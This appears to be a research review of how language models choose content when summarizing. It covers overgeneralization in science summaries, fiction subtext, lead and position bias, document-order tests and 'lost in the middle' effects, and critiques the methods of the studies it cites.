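According to the Harwick item, the council "expects to raise £2 million" from selling the pool's site. A summary that omits the sale is incomplete but still accurate, whereas one stating that the sale "will raise £2 million" drops a qualification and leads readers to believe something the item doesn't support. A checker looking for the £2 million could easily count the second summary as a match.

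In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for changes of this second kind in 4,900 summaries by ten models. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without specifying which or how many of its members it applied to ("children like sweets"), described a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

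According to the conclusion of one trial's abstract, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in this group. The summary left out the dose, the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of an effect on body mass index, and it added a claim about safety that is not in the abstract's conclusion.

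Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, only 20 contained a broad conclusion. With a simple request for a summary, the newer models produced these results:

| | Summaries with a broad conclusion | Broad conclusion absent from the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 |

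The opposite change, from a broad conclusion to a narrower one, happened in at most five summaries per model. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing science because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This recommendation is reasonable for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the older Claude 2, which had 19 broad conclusions. But the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are almost identical to those for ChatGPT-4.5, which they list among the models that overgeneralized.

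Models also seem to add fewer broad conclusions when they summarize general science than when they summarize medicine. Peters and Chin-Yee used another 100 abstracts from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and subtracting the medical figures from their totals shows that 88 of these already contained a broad conclusion. So did 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of them, and between 83 and 88 of the summaries by each of three other older models. On the medical abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo's count rose from 20 to 50. Models can't add many broad conclusions to texts that mostly have them already, so this difference doesn't show that they treat qualifications differently in the two fields.

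#### Comparison with expert writers

Peters and Chin-Yee compared *NEJM Journal Watch*'s expert summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The models' summaries were significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions, but the expert summaries were not. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

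The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which exaggerates the difference because 4.85 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 40% of the expert summaries contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice as many. The odds varied widely by model, from about 2 times the experts' odds for GPT-4 Turbo (used through its API) to 17 times for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include any Claude models.

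Some of the difference may come from verb tense. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more irregular heartbeats of a certain kind, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. This counts as broader, like the dulaglutide summary, but it would mislead few readers as badly. For all four older models, the number of summaries that introduced a broad conclusion equals the number that changed from past to present tense, so tense probably played a part in most of these cases. Top medical journals often report results in the past tense. If *Journal Watch* writers do the same, they will look more careful by this measure even when they drop as many doses and time limits as the models do.

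The older models seldom added recommendations. Across its summaries of all 200 abstracts, each model added three to six recommendations that the abstracts didn't make and dropped four to ten that they did. So although Trienes and colleagues found that GPT-4o had a strong tendency to keep implications and recommendations when summarizing clinical trials, this doesn't necessarily mean that models invent them.

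Asking for accuracy often made the summaries worse. When the prompt told the models not to introduce inaccuracies, the number of summaries with broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek and from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reducing the randomness of the output to a minimum lowered the odds of a broad conclusion by 76% in the older models that the researchers could adjust.

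#### Do newer models still prefer broad wording?

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked laypeople, experts, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 how best to report a statistically significant finding with a medium-sized effect. The options included "XYZ is an effective treatment" and "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the first, unqualified wording 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to people, choosing "this study suggests" 56% of the time, compared with 64% for people.

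Both models also rated one-sentence research conclusions as more credible, and as applying to more people, than laypeople did. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the conclusions lower than laypeople did on both measures.

None of this shows what the newer models write when they summarize a paper, because models may not follow their stated preferences. People may not either, since 108 of the 200 abstracts in the earlier study contained some kind of broad conclusion.

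### Short fiction

A short story can leave its most important content unstated. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked nine experienced writers to judge summaries of their own stories by GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 70B. The 25 stories had never appeared online, so the models could not have picked up summaries or analysis of them in training. The target length for each summary was about 400 words, and Claude refused to summarize two stories.

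On a scale of 1 to 4, the writers rated how well each summary covered the important parts of the plot. GPT-4 averaged 3.48, Claude 3.17 and Llama 2.40. Llama was at a disadvantage because it could only process the longer stories in pieces. GPT-4 received the top rating for 56% of its summaries, and Claude for 39%.

Most of the writers also marked individual faults. They marked 64 passages as too vague about something important, but only 14 as including something insignificant. Just six of those 14 were in summaries by GPT-4 and Claude. The writers could mark only what was in a summary, so these counts don't include content that the models left out completely. In one story the narrator desperately needs money, and Claude's summary never mentioned that a medical crisis had put her in debt, so it didn't explain why she acted as she did.

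The models also added interpretations that the story didn't support. The writers marked 18 of these in GPT-4's summaries, 16 in Claude's and 70 in Llama's. But they liked some of the analysis, and one said a summary contained insights they hadn't had themselves.

All three models' summaries received lower average ratings when the story had an unreliable narrator, one the reader isn't meant to trust. One such narrator says he wants a "small, normal life" and thinks the girl he has met is just like him. GPT-4 wrote that the two shared a desire for a simple life, but the only evidence is the narrator's word, and he also says that she loves traveling. The summary repeats a character's claim and leaves out the reason to doubt it, which is similar to dropping "expects" from the Harwick item.

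We can't tell from this study whether people would have done better, because no people summarized the stories. Authors know what they meant to imply, but another careful reader might have missed some of the same hints. The difference between reliable and unreliable narrators was also small for GPT-4 (3.45 and 3.28) and came from only 25 stories.

### Differences by genre

Results for one genre do not reliably predict results for another. In GUMsley, for example, how closely GPT-4 matched human summaries on salient entities varied widely between genres. The table below includes the clinical trials and meetings from the study by Trienes and colleagues. "Over-select" and "under-select" are relative to people where a human comparison exists.

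| Genre | What models over-select | What models under-select | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Possibly general context, compared with an older system trained on human references | No clear difference from freelance writers in the number of facts | Weak: GPT-3 models from 2022, and mostly readers' preferences |
| One-line summaries of biomedical papers | No clear difference | No clear difference | Weak: a very large sample, but it compares wording instead of facts |
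| Medical research | Broad conclusions; in GPT-4o's trial summaries, implications and recommendations | Qualifications such as dose and duration; in GPT-4o's trial summaries, the comparison between groups | Fairly strong for several models up to early 2025, but not for Claude |
| General science abstracts | No clear difference from the abstracts | No clear difference from the abstracts | Weak: four older models, and most abstracts were already broad |
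| Short fiction | Unsupported interpretation | Specific details, motives and subtext | Good evidence of faults in three models from 2023, but no human summaries to compare |
| Meetings | Not known | Not known | Moderate evidence that overall priorities are close to those of experts, from ten questions |

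## How much of the choice comes from being near the start?

Summarization models trained on news in the 2010s relied heavily on a sentence's position in the article. When researchers removed that cue during training, one such model scored worse than a rule that copies the start of each article. Some prompted language models also favour whatever comes first, though the effect is usually smaller and varies by model.

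### Why the start of a news article is a good guess

News reporters usually put the most newsworthy facts in the first paragraphs and leave details and background for later, a structure called the inverted pyramid. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) asked people to select the most important sentences in 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Nearly 60% of the selections came from the first third of the article, about 25% from the second third and 15% from the last. Someone who hasn't read an article therefore has the best chance of picking important sentences by choosing from the top.

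A lead baseline summarizes an article by copying its opening. The most common version, Lead-3, copies the first three sentences. According to *Leveraging Lead Bias for Zero-shot Abstractive News Summarization* (2019), Lead-3 had a higher ROUGE score than many deep-learning models on two large news collections. Kryściński and colleagues found that the best models of the time were only slightly ahead of it. In the *OrderSum* study, GPT-4o did slightly worse than Lead-3 on CNN/DailyMail.

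The same guess works badly for texts without an inverted pyramid. Kedzie, McKeown and Daumé (2018), in *Content Selection in Deep Learning Models of Summarization*, trained extractive models on three news collections and on personal stories, workplace meetings and medical journal articles. They then trained one of the models again on documents whose sentences they had shuffled, so that it couldn't learn where important sentences usually appear. They tested both versions on documents in their normal order. These are the ROUGE-2 recall scores, in percent:

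| | Copying the opening | Trained on normal order | Trained on shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail news | 24.4 | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| New York Times news | 32.3 | 35.7 | 25.6 |
| DUC 2002 news | 21.5 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
| Personal stories | 10.9 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| Meetings | 2.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Medical articles | 9.3 | 17.7 | 14.9 |

On all three news collections, the model trained on normal documents was only a little better than copying the opening, and the one trained on shuffled documents was worse. Shuffling made no significant difference for personal stories and slightly improved the score for meetings.

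The words themselves mattered little in news. When Kedzie and colleagues hid every noun from a similar model, its CNN/DailyMail score fell by only 0.1 points, compared with 3.9 points for shuffling. Of the sentences the model selected from these articles, 58% were also in the opening that the lead baseline copied. Yet in the training data, 28% of the sentences that best matched the human references came from the second half of the article, so important content also appeared there.

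For medical articles, shuffling lowered the score by 2.8 points even though copying the opening worked poorly, so the model had probably learned something about position other than "choose the start". It might have learned to look for conclusions near the end.

Shuffling also breaks the connections between sentences, which could have caused some of these losses. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization* (2019) did more to test position, coherence and context separately, and attributed the drop mainly to the missing position clues.

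### Important content that happens to come early

Many studies plot where in the source a summary's content comes from. A peak at the start may occur because the important facts are there or because the model favours early material regardless of its importance (lead bias), and the plot looks the same in both cases.

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) divided product reviews and news interviews into thirds and measured how similar in meaning each third was to summaries by GPT-3.5 and three small models. On average, the summaries were slightly closer to the first third than to the other two. For GPT-3.5's summaries of the reviews, the similarities to the first, middle and last thirds were 0.848, 0.826 and 0.825. They counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the first third was more than 0.05 higher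 than its similarity to the middle third, and about 6% of summaries met this threshold.

But a reviewer may well start with the verdict, and an interviewer usually introduces the subject first. The 6% also lacks a comparison, because the score doesn't count summaries that lean towards the middle by the same amount.

Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra (2024), in *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models*, counted a model's focus on one part of an article as position bias only where it differed from the focus of human summaries. They matched each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the article, noted which tenth of the article it came from, and measured the distance between the model's distribution and the human one. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 stayed close to the human pattern on two news collections and on Reddit posts. On XSum, where summaries are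 only one or two sentences long, both models drew on the opening far more than the human summaries did.

The XSum result may partly reflect the dataset. Its references are the articles' own bold openings, so they don't show which parts a person would use when summarizing the remaining text. Comparing distributions can also miss differences within individual articles. If people take the opening of one article and the ending of another, while a model does the reverse, the two distributions are identical.

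### The order test

An order test moves the same content to another place in the input, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the summary changes.

Suppose one version of the Harwick item opens with the pool's £180,000 loss and mentions the protest in the middle, and a second version swaps the two. A model summarizes each version 100 times. These invented numbers show how often it keeps each fact:

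| | When first | When in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| The pool's loss | 60% | 35% |
| The protest | 55% | 30% |

The model includes the loss in 60% of summaries when it comes first and in 35% when it comes in the middle. The fact is the same in both cases, so the 25-point difference is due to its position.

In the first version, the model kept the opening fact, the loss, 60% of the time and the middle fact 30% of the time. The second version shows that 25 points of that 30-point difference come from position and only 5 from the facts themselves. Someone who saw only the first version might conclude that the model treats the loss as much more important than the other fact.

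The number of summaries also affects how precise the estimate is. With 100 summaries per version, the 95% confidence interval for the 25-point difference runs from about 12 to 38 points, but with 20 per version it would include zero.

Reordering the sentences of a single article can change its summary without the summarizer being at fault. A reporter who opens with a fact is telling readers that it is the main point, and a good summarizer might reasonably give it more weight. Moving a sentence can also leave a phrase such as "the vote" without anything to refer to. Reordering separate documents is a cleaner test when they could just as well come in any order.

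### Moving whole documents

#### Tweets grouped by dialect

Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, ran this kind of test on 25 collections of 90 tweets, each collection about a single topic. Every collection had 30 tweets in African-American English, 30 in what the dataset calls Hispanic-aligned language and 30 in White-aligned language. Seven models each wrote four five-sentence summaries of every collection, one with the tweets shuffled and three with each group's tweets kept together and a different group first each time.

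Olabisi and Agrawal then measured how similar in meaning each summary was to each group's tweets. Across the three grouped orders, every group comes first once, second once and third once. Averaging their results by place therefore cancels out differences between the groups:

| Average similarity to the group in | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMERA | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
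| BART | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| LED | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| T5 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| PEGASUS | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Six of the seven models favoured the group that came first, and the second and third places were about equal. This preference was much smaller for GPT-3.5 than for BART or PRIMERA, which are older, specialized models.

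Olabisi and Agrawal conclude that all the models favour the first group, but order hardly affected Claude 3 Opus's summaries. They were slightly closer to the White-aligned tweets than to the others in all four orders, including the shuffled one, so position can't explain that imbalance.

Ordinary quality scores would not have revealed the problem, because the models' average ROUGE-L score against human summaries was between 0.14 and 0.15 for every order. The preference for early text disappeared when the tweets were shuffled. No model's summaries then shared noticeably more words with the first tweets than with later ones. Olabisi and Agrawal suggest that models favour early text only when it is written in a similar style, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

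#### News articles with opposing views

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on news articles about abortion. The study worked as follows:

1. Ma collected 120 articles from six US news outlets and labeled each by hand as supporting abortion rights, opposing them or neutral.
2. The articles formed 40 sets of three, with one of each kind. Articles in the same set were of similar length, and lengths overall ranged from 300 to 1,600 words.
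3. Gemini summarized each set in all six possible orders, which gave 240 summaries. The prompt asked for a neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that represented all sides fairly.
4. Ma compared each summary with each of its three source articles, using three automatic measures.

The first measure was ROUGE-L. The second, BERTScore, matches each word in one text to the word in the other with the closest meaning in context, so paraphrases can also score well. The third, SummaC, uses an entailment model to estimate whether the article supports the summary's sentences.

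Only BERTScore showed a clear effect of order. The table gives the average difference in BERTScore when the same kind of article was in one place instead of another:

| Kind of article | First minus second | First minus third | Second minus third | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports abortion rights | 0.038 | 0.028 | −0.010 | 0.072 |
| Neutral | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.071 |
| Opposes abortion rights | 0.024 | 0.021 | −0.003 | 0.038 |

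Position accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores for two kinds of article and 4% for the third (eta squared, η²). All the differences between first place and the other two places were statistically significant, but none between second and third were. This matches the tweet study, where only first place brought an advantage.

The η² values probably understate how much order matters for a given article. Ma's analysis treated the 240 scores for each kind of article as separate observations, although they came from only 40 articles. Much of the variation therefore comes from differences between articles rather than from order. Comparing each article only with itself in other positions would have removed this variation, and might also have found an effect on ROUGE-L for articles supporting abortion rights, where the effect narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.055).

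It is less clear what the model did differently. Ma thinks it mostly adopted the first article's vocabulary and way of arguing, which would explain why BERTScore changed and SummaC didn't. If so, the summaries may have contained the same facts from each article whatever order the articles came in, with only the wording closer to the first article's. Checking for content units would settle this, but Ma didn't. The study also covers just one model and one political topic.

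#### Newer models

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) tested nine models that accept video, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model two or four short videos to summarize separately. They put each video in every position and measured how much of a human-written description each summary covered.

The models showed no general preference for the first video. With pairs of short videos about household activities, GPT-5.4 covered the first video better and Gemini 3.1 Pro covered the second better, both by a wide margin. With four such videos, both models covered the later ones slightly better. With news videos, both models covered earlier and later ones about equally well. Each setting used only 27 groups of videos, so some of the larger differences may be due to chance.

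These results don't contradict Ma's, because the task was different. Each video had its own summary with a fixed number of sentences, so the videos didn't share space in a single summary.

Question answering gives a more encouraging picture of recent models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the one document that contained an answer to different places among 20 documents. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.1 percentage points between the best and worst places, compared with 6.8 points for a small version of Qwen3. (Such tests have often found a U-shaped pattern, with the worst results in the middle.)

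But a question tells the model what to look for, while a summary requires it to decide what is important. A model may find the £180,000 loss anywhere in a long file when asked about it, yet leave it out of a summary unless it comes first. Order can also matter more when the sources disagree. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026), the first piece of evidence contributed most to the answers of two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, even after the researchers shuffled the evidence.

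### Would people pass the order test?

People often give extra weight to information they encounter first (primacy) or last (recency), and Alessa and colleagues cite psychological research on both effects. The same is probably true when people summarize, but the existing studies of human summaries can't confirm this because they didn't move content to different positions in the text.

People chose early sentences in the data that Kryściński and colleagues collected, but reporters had put the important facts first in those articles, so people may have chosen the sentences for their content rather than their position. This could also explain why readers' highlights tend to come from near the start of a web page.

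Olabisi and Agrawal found that two human summaries of each tweet collection drew about equally on early and late tweets, and took this as a sign that the order hadn't influenced the writers. But the writers had seen the tweets only in shuffled order, and the models showed no preference for early tweets in that order either. A person who read 30 tweets from one group before any others might favour that group too.

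A fair comparison would give different people different versions of the same input, since anyone who had read one version would already know what the other said. If people kept Harwick's loss in 60% of summaries when it came first and 45% when it was in the middle, their order effect would be 15 percentage points. The model's effect of 25 points would then be only 10 points larger.

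## Do models neglect the middle of long inputs?

Language models from 2023 and 2024 often handled material in the middle of a long input worse than material at its start or end, a weakness researchers call "lost in the middle". The evidence is strong for question answering and weaker for summarization. With very long inputs, some of these models favoured the end and did worst with material near the start. Newer models show smaller or less regular effects, though most of that evidence comes from tasks other than summarization.

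### The U-shaped curve

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer. The others looked relevant but didn't contain it. The researchers moved the passage with the answer to different places and counted how often the model's reply included a correct answer. These are the percentages for 20 passages:

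| Place of the answer | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was more accurate when the passage containing the answer was near the start or end of the input than when it was in the middle. Its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when that passage was tenth instead of first. This was lower than the 56.1% it scored from memory, with no passages at all. But the accuracy of Claude 1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than five points across positions. The inputs were also short by current standards, at about 3,000 tokens.

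The models might have treated the search results as ranked by relevance and so given less weight to later ones. To test this, Liu and colleagues shuffled the other passages and stated in the prompt that the order was random, but the U-shape remained.

A second task tested little besides search. The models received up to 300 pairs of random codes and had to return the partner of one code. Claude 1.3 was nearly perfect wherever the pair was in the list, while the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy in its worst case. When the researchers put the requested code before the list as well as after it, this model's accuracy on 300 pairs rose to 100%. The same change made little difference on the Wikipedia questions.

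### Why finding a fact is a different task

Suppose the pool's £180,000 loss appears only on page 150 of a 300-page council file. A model that can't report the figure when asked has made a mistake, but a summary of the whole file could reasonably leave it out. Calling that omission neglect would require an order test.

The opposite error is also possible. If the file's conclusions repeat the loss, a summary can include it even though the model didn't use page 150. Many long documents repeat important points this way. A scientific paper usually states its main claims in the introduction and again at the end, so even an excellent summary might match the ends more closely than the middle.

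### Tracing summaries back to their sources

Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, looked for the U-shape in summaries by six models: Flan-UL2, two sizes of Llama 2, XGen-7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. They used five datasets of short texts, such as news articles and chats, and five of long ones, such as scientific papers, government reports and TV transcripts.

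The researchers searched the source for each pair of adjacent words in a summary and counted the matches in each twentieth of the text. For the human reference summaries, the matches were skewed towards the start of the source on eight of the ten datasets. The skew was stronger for the models' summaries, and their distribution of matches differed significantly from the human one in 51 of 55 comparisons.

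This comparison is unfair for the long texts because some models could not read the whole source. The government reports averaged about 11,000 tokens, and Llama 2 could take in only about 4,000. Ravaut and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis on only the text each model could read. They matched each summary to the source sentences that overlapped most with its wording and noted which tenth of the readable text those sentences came from.

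The first and last tenths of the input contributed much more to the summaries than the others. This U-shape was clear for every model on medical papers and TV transcripts. The peak at the end probably doesn't just reflect where documents put important content, because the text a model could read sometimes stopped before the document ended. For Llama 2, it usually stopped partway through a TV transcript, where there is no reason to expect especially important content.

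A third analysis compared the quality of each summary with the average position of the content that the human reference used. Scores were mostly lower when this content came later. The correlation between position and ROUGE-2 was −0.59 for Mistral 7B on government reports, but it averaged about −0.10 for GPT-3.5 across the long datasets. These correlations suggest a preference for early content, but they can't show whether models neglect the middle, because content split evenly between the start and the end also has an average position in the middle.

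#### Moving and replacing documents

Ravaut and colleagues also ran two experiments on sets of five news articles or seven scientific abstracts. In one, they placed one relevant document among unrelated ones, labeled each document as relevant or irrelevant, and asked for a summary of the relevant one. Scores dropped noticeably when the relevant document was neither first nor last. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did best when it was in either of those positions, XGen-7B and Mistral 7B when it was first, and Flan-UL2 when it was last. Because the labels told the models which document mattered, this experiment is closer to the Wikipedia task than to content selection.

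In the other experiment, the researchers kept the first and last documents and replaced the ones in between with unrelated text. GPT-3.5 still reached 90% of its normal score on news and 96% on abstracts, averaged over five measures. They concluded from the two experiments that models "largely ignore the middle".

The detailed results don't support such a strong conclusion. One of the five measures, BERTScore, barely changes between good and bad summaries, which pulls the average towards 100%. On an automatic score based on atomic content units, GPT-3.5 fell from 18.5 to 15.3 on news. It also fell to 15.9 when the researchers removed the middle articles without replacing them. A model that ignored those articles would have done about as well without them.

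#### The MiddleSum benchmark

Ravaut and colleagues built MiddleSum to test the problem on natural documents. From the five long datasets, they chose 225 items in which every source sentence matching the human reference came after the first 1,200 words. All the models they tested scored worse on MiddleSum than on random samples of the same datasets.

MiddleSum's name is a little misleading because its selection rule excludes the start of the text but not the end. It can therefore show that models do worse when important content doesn't come early, but this could be lead bias rather than neglect of the middle. The average item is about 11,000 tokens long, so Llama 2 could process only about a third of it and may not have received the important part.

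### Getting the middle wrong

A model can also include the middle of a text but report it inaccurately. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, tested this on news articles, abstracts and scientific papers, treating each section of a paper as a document. They also used two newer datasets with 10 and 100 documents per summary. Their models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral. For the 100-document sets, they used existing summaries by GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

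Wan and colleagues first had to separate faithfulness from coverage. In a five-sentence summary of five documents, each sentence might accurately report a different document. If a program checks the whole summary against one document at a time, each document supports only one sentence in five, so the summary looks 20% faithful. The researchers instead scored each sentence against only the document that supported it best, which correctly gives the summary 100%.

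With this correction, most models showed a U-shaped pattern on news and both kinds of scientific paper: they were less faithful to the middle documents than to the first and last ones. Mixtral favoured the start more strongly. The main text also describes the results for abstracts as U-shaped, but the appendix describes them as mostly showing a preference for the start and suggests that these inputs, at about 800 words, are too short for a full U. On the 100-document sets, GPT-4o and Claude were less faithful to the middle, while Gemini was more faithful to it.

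MiniCheck, the program that judged support, was not very accurate. Wan and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones and found a balanced accuracy of 85% on medical papers, but only 62% on other scientific papers and 57% on news. Guessing would score 50%, so the U-shape for news depends on a checker that was only slightly better than chance. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate on average when it checked a summary against the whole source, but reordering the documents changed its accuracy by up to 7.8 points. A checker that misses information in the middle of its input could mark accurate sentences about it as unsupported, so Wan and colleagues recommend checking one document at a time.

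Whether models neglect the middle is mainly a question of coverage, which Wan and colleagues measure in an appendix. They check every summary sentence against every document to see how much of the summary each document supports. Their graphs show either a U-shape or a preference for the start, which supports what Ravaut and colleagues found and extends it to newer models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. However, they don't compare these results with human summaries, so some of the pattern could come from where the important content was.

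#### What reordering changed

Wan and colleagues then sorted the documents so that those most similar to the human reference came first, in the middle or last, and had GPT-4o summarize each version. These are its faithfulness scores:

| | Original order | Key documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
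| News | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Abstracts | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| 100-document sets | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The paper says summaries were generally most faithful when the documents were in their original order or the key documents came first, but putting the key documents first didn't give the highest score on any dataset.

The middle position gave the lowest scores for abstracts and, by a small margin, for news. For abstracts, the score fell from 70.1 in the original order to 62.1, but this drop probably overstates the effect of position. The original order was already random, so if only position mattered, it should score between the best and worst sorted versions. It scored higher than all three, which suggests that something else about the sorting lowered the scores, or that a sample of 100 examples is too noisy. Among the sorted versions alone, the middle scored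 about six points lower than the two ends.

For both kinds of scientific paper, the middle was the best position, though the differences were small. With 100 documents, GPT-4o scored much higher when the key ones came last (84.6) than when they came first (62.7), and the middle was slightly better than the start. These scores show a strong advantage for the end rather than a U-shape.

### Summaries of 100 documents

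Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) built the 100-document sets for *Summary of a Haystack* so that they would know in advance what a good summary should contain. They had language models invent specific facts, which they call insights, and write news articles or conversations that included them. For example, one insight in a set of conversations about exams is that a student recommends a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study. Each insight appears in at least five documents, and a set averages about 93,000 tokens.

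The models then received a question, such as what the students say about managing stress, and had to answer it in a fixed number of bullet points with citations. The coverage score gives 100 for each insight the summary fully includes and 50 for a partial match. The citation score measures whether the summary cites the right documents for the insights it covers, and the joint score combines the two.

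Two people also wrote ten summaries, but they received only the relevant documents because reading a whole set would have taken too long. These are the coverage scores:

| | All 100 documents | Relevant documents only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 76.2 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4o | 66.1 | 76.6 |
| People | not tested | 74.5 |

When given the same documents as people, Claude and GPT-4o covered slightly more of the insights than people did. With irrelevant material added, GPT-4o scored about ten points lower and Claude about five, while Gemini did slightly better with all the documents. Laban and colleagues emphasize that people had a much higher joint score than any model, but this was because people cited their sources better. The results are little evidence that these models were much worse than people at picking out the right content, at least when they had a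 question to guide them.

The researchers also moved all the relevant documents to the start or the end:

| Joint score | Start | End | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 24.1 | 11.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.4 | 28.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.1 | 38.9 | 37.9 |

Laban and colleagues say this confirms the lost-in-the-middle pattern, but they never put all the relevant documents in the middle. Scores were lowest when the documents were in random order, but that order scattered the relevant documents, which may be easier to use when they are next to each other. The joint score also doesn't distinguish missed insights from incorrect citations.

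The experiment does show that GPT-4o and Claude did better with relevant material at the end than at the start, which fits the results of Wan and colleagues for GPT-4o. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, also found that most models favoured text near the end when they had to find a single fact. Some versions of Llama 3 still favoured the start, but in long inputs, models often did better with a fact in the middle than with one at the beginning.

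The curve therefore seems to change with input length. Wan and colleagues saw signs of this when they added documents one at a time. On scientific and medical papers, faithfulness fell at first and then began to recover, perhaps because the models focused more on the later documents. Summaries of whole novels also tend to emphasize the ending.

### Attempts to fix the problem

The simplest remedy is to ask. Ravaut and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to pay attention to the middle too. They also tried two ways of dividing the text into blocks of about 1,500 words. In hierarchical summarization, the model summarizes each block separately and then summarizes those summaries. In incremental summarization, it reads one block at a time and updates a running summary. These are the scores on MiddleSum, based on atomic content units:

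| | Normal prompt | Told to use the middle | Hierarchical | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.8 | 12.4 | 13.2 | 12.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 12.9 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 12.5 |
| XGen-7B | 12.5 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 11.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.4 | 15.1 | 12.2 | 12.1 |

None of the methods helped much, and dividing the text made GPT-3.5 considerably worse. Llama 2's small gains may have come only because it could now process the whole document. The results also varied by genre. Hierarchical summarization raised Llama 2 7B's score from 13.6 to 15.6 on scientific papers but lowered it from 16.6 to 11.6 on news. Ravaut and colleagues suggest that scientific papers suit the method because they already have clear sections.

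Dividing a text also forces the model to choose what to keep before it has read the whole text. In the 300-page council file, the model might leave the pool's £180,000 loss out of its summary of the accounts because the figure looks routine. When it later reads about the proposed closure, it can no longer include the loss.

Wan and colleagues tested similar methods with GPT-4o. Telling it to focus on the start, middle or end sometimes made the summary more faithful to that part, but the instructions often had the wrong effect. On medical papers, for example, telling GPT-4o to focus on the start gave the best results for the middle.

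Hierarchical and incremental summarization made GPT-4o less faithful than the normal prompt on every dataset. With incremental updating, it tended either to keep its existing summary, which favoured the first document, or to rewrite it around the newest one. On three datasets some documents received no score, apparently because no summary sentence came from them. Wan and colleagues conclude that incremental updating replaces neglect of the middle with a preference for the end. They also tried summarizing the documents in every possible order and merging the results, which takes 120 summaries for five documents, but this didn't help either.

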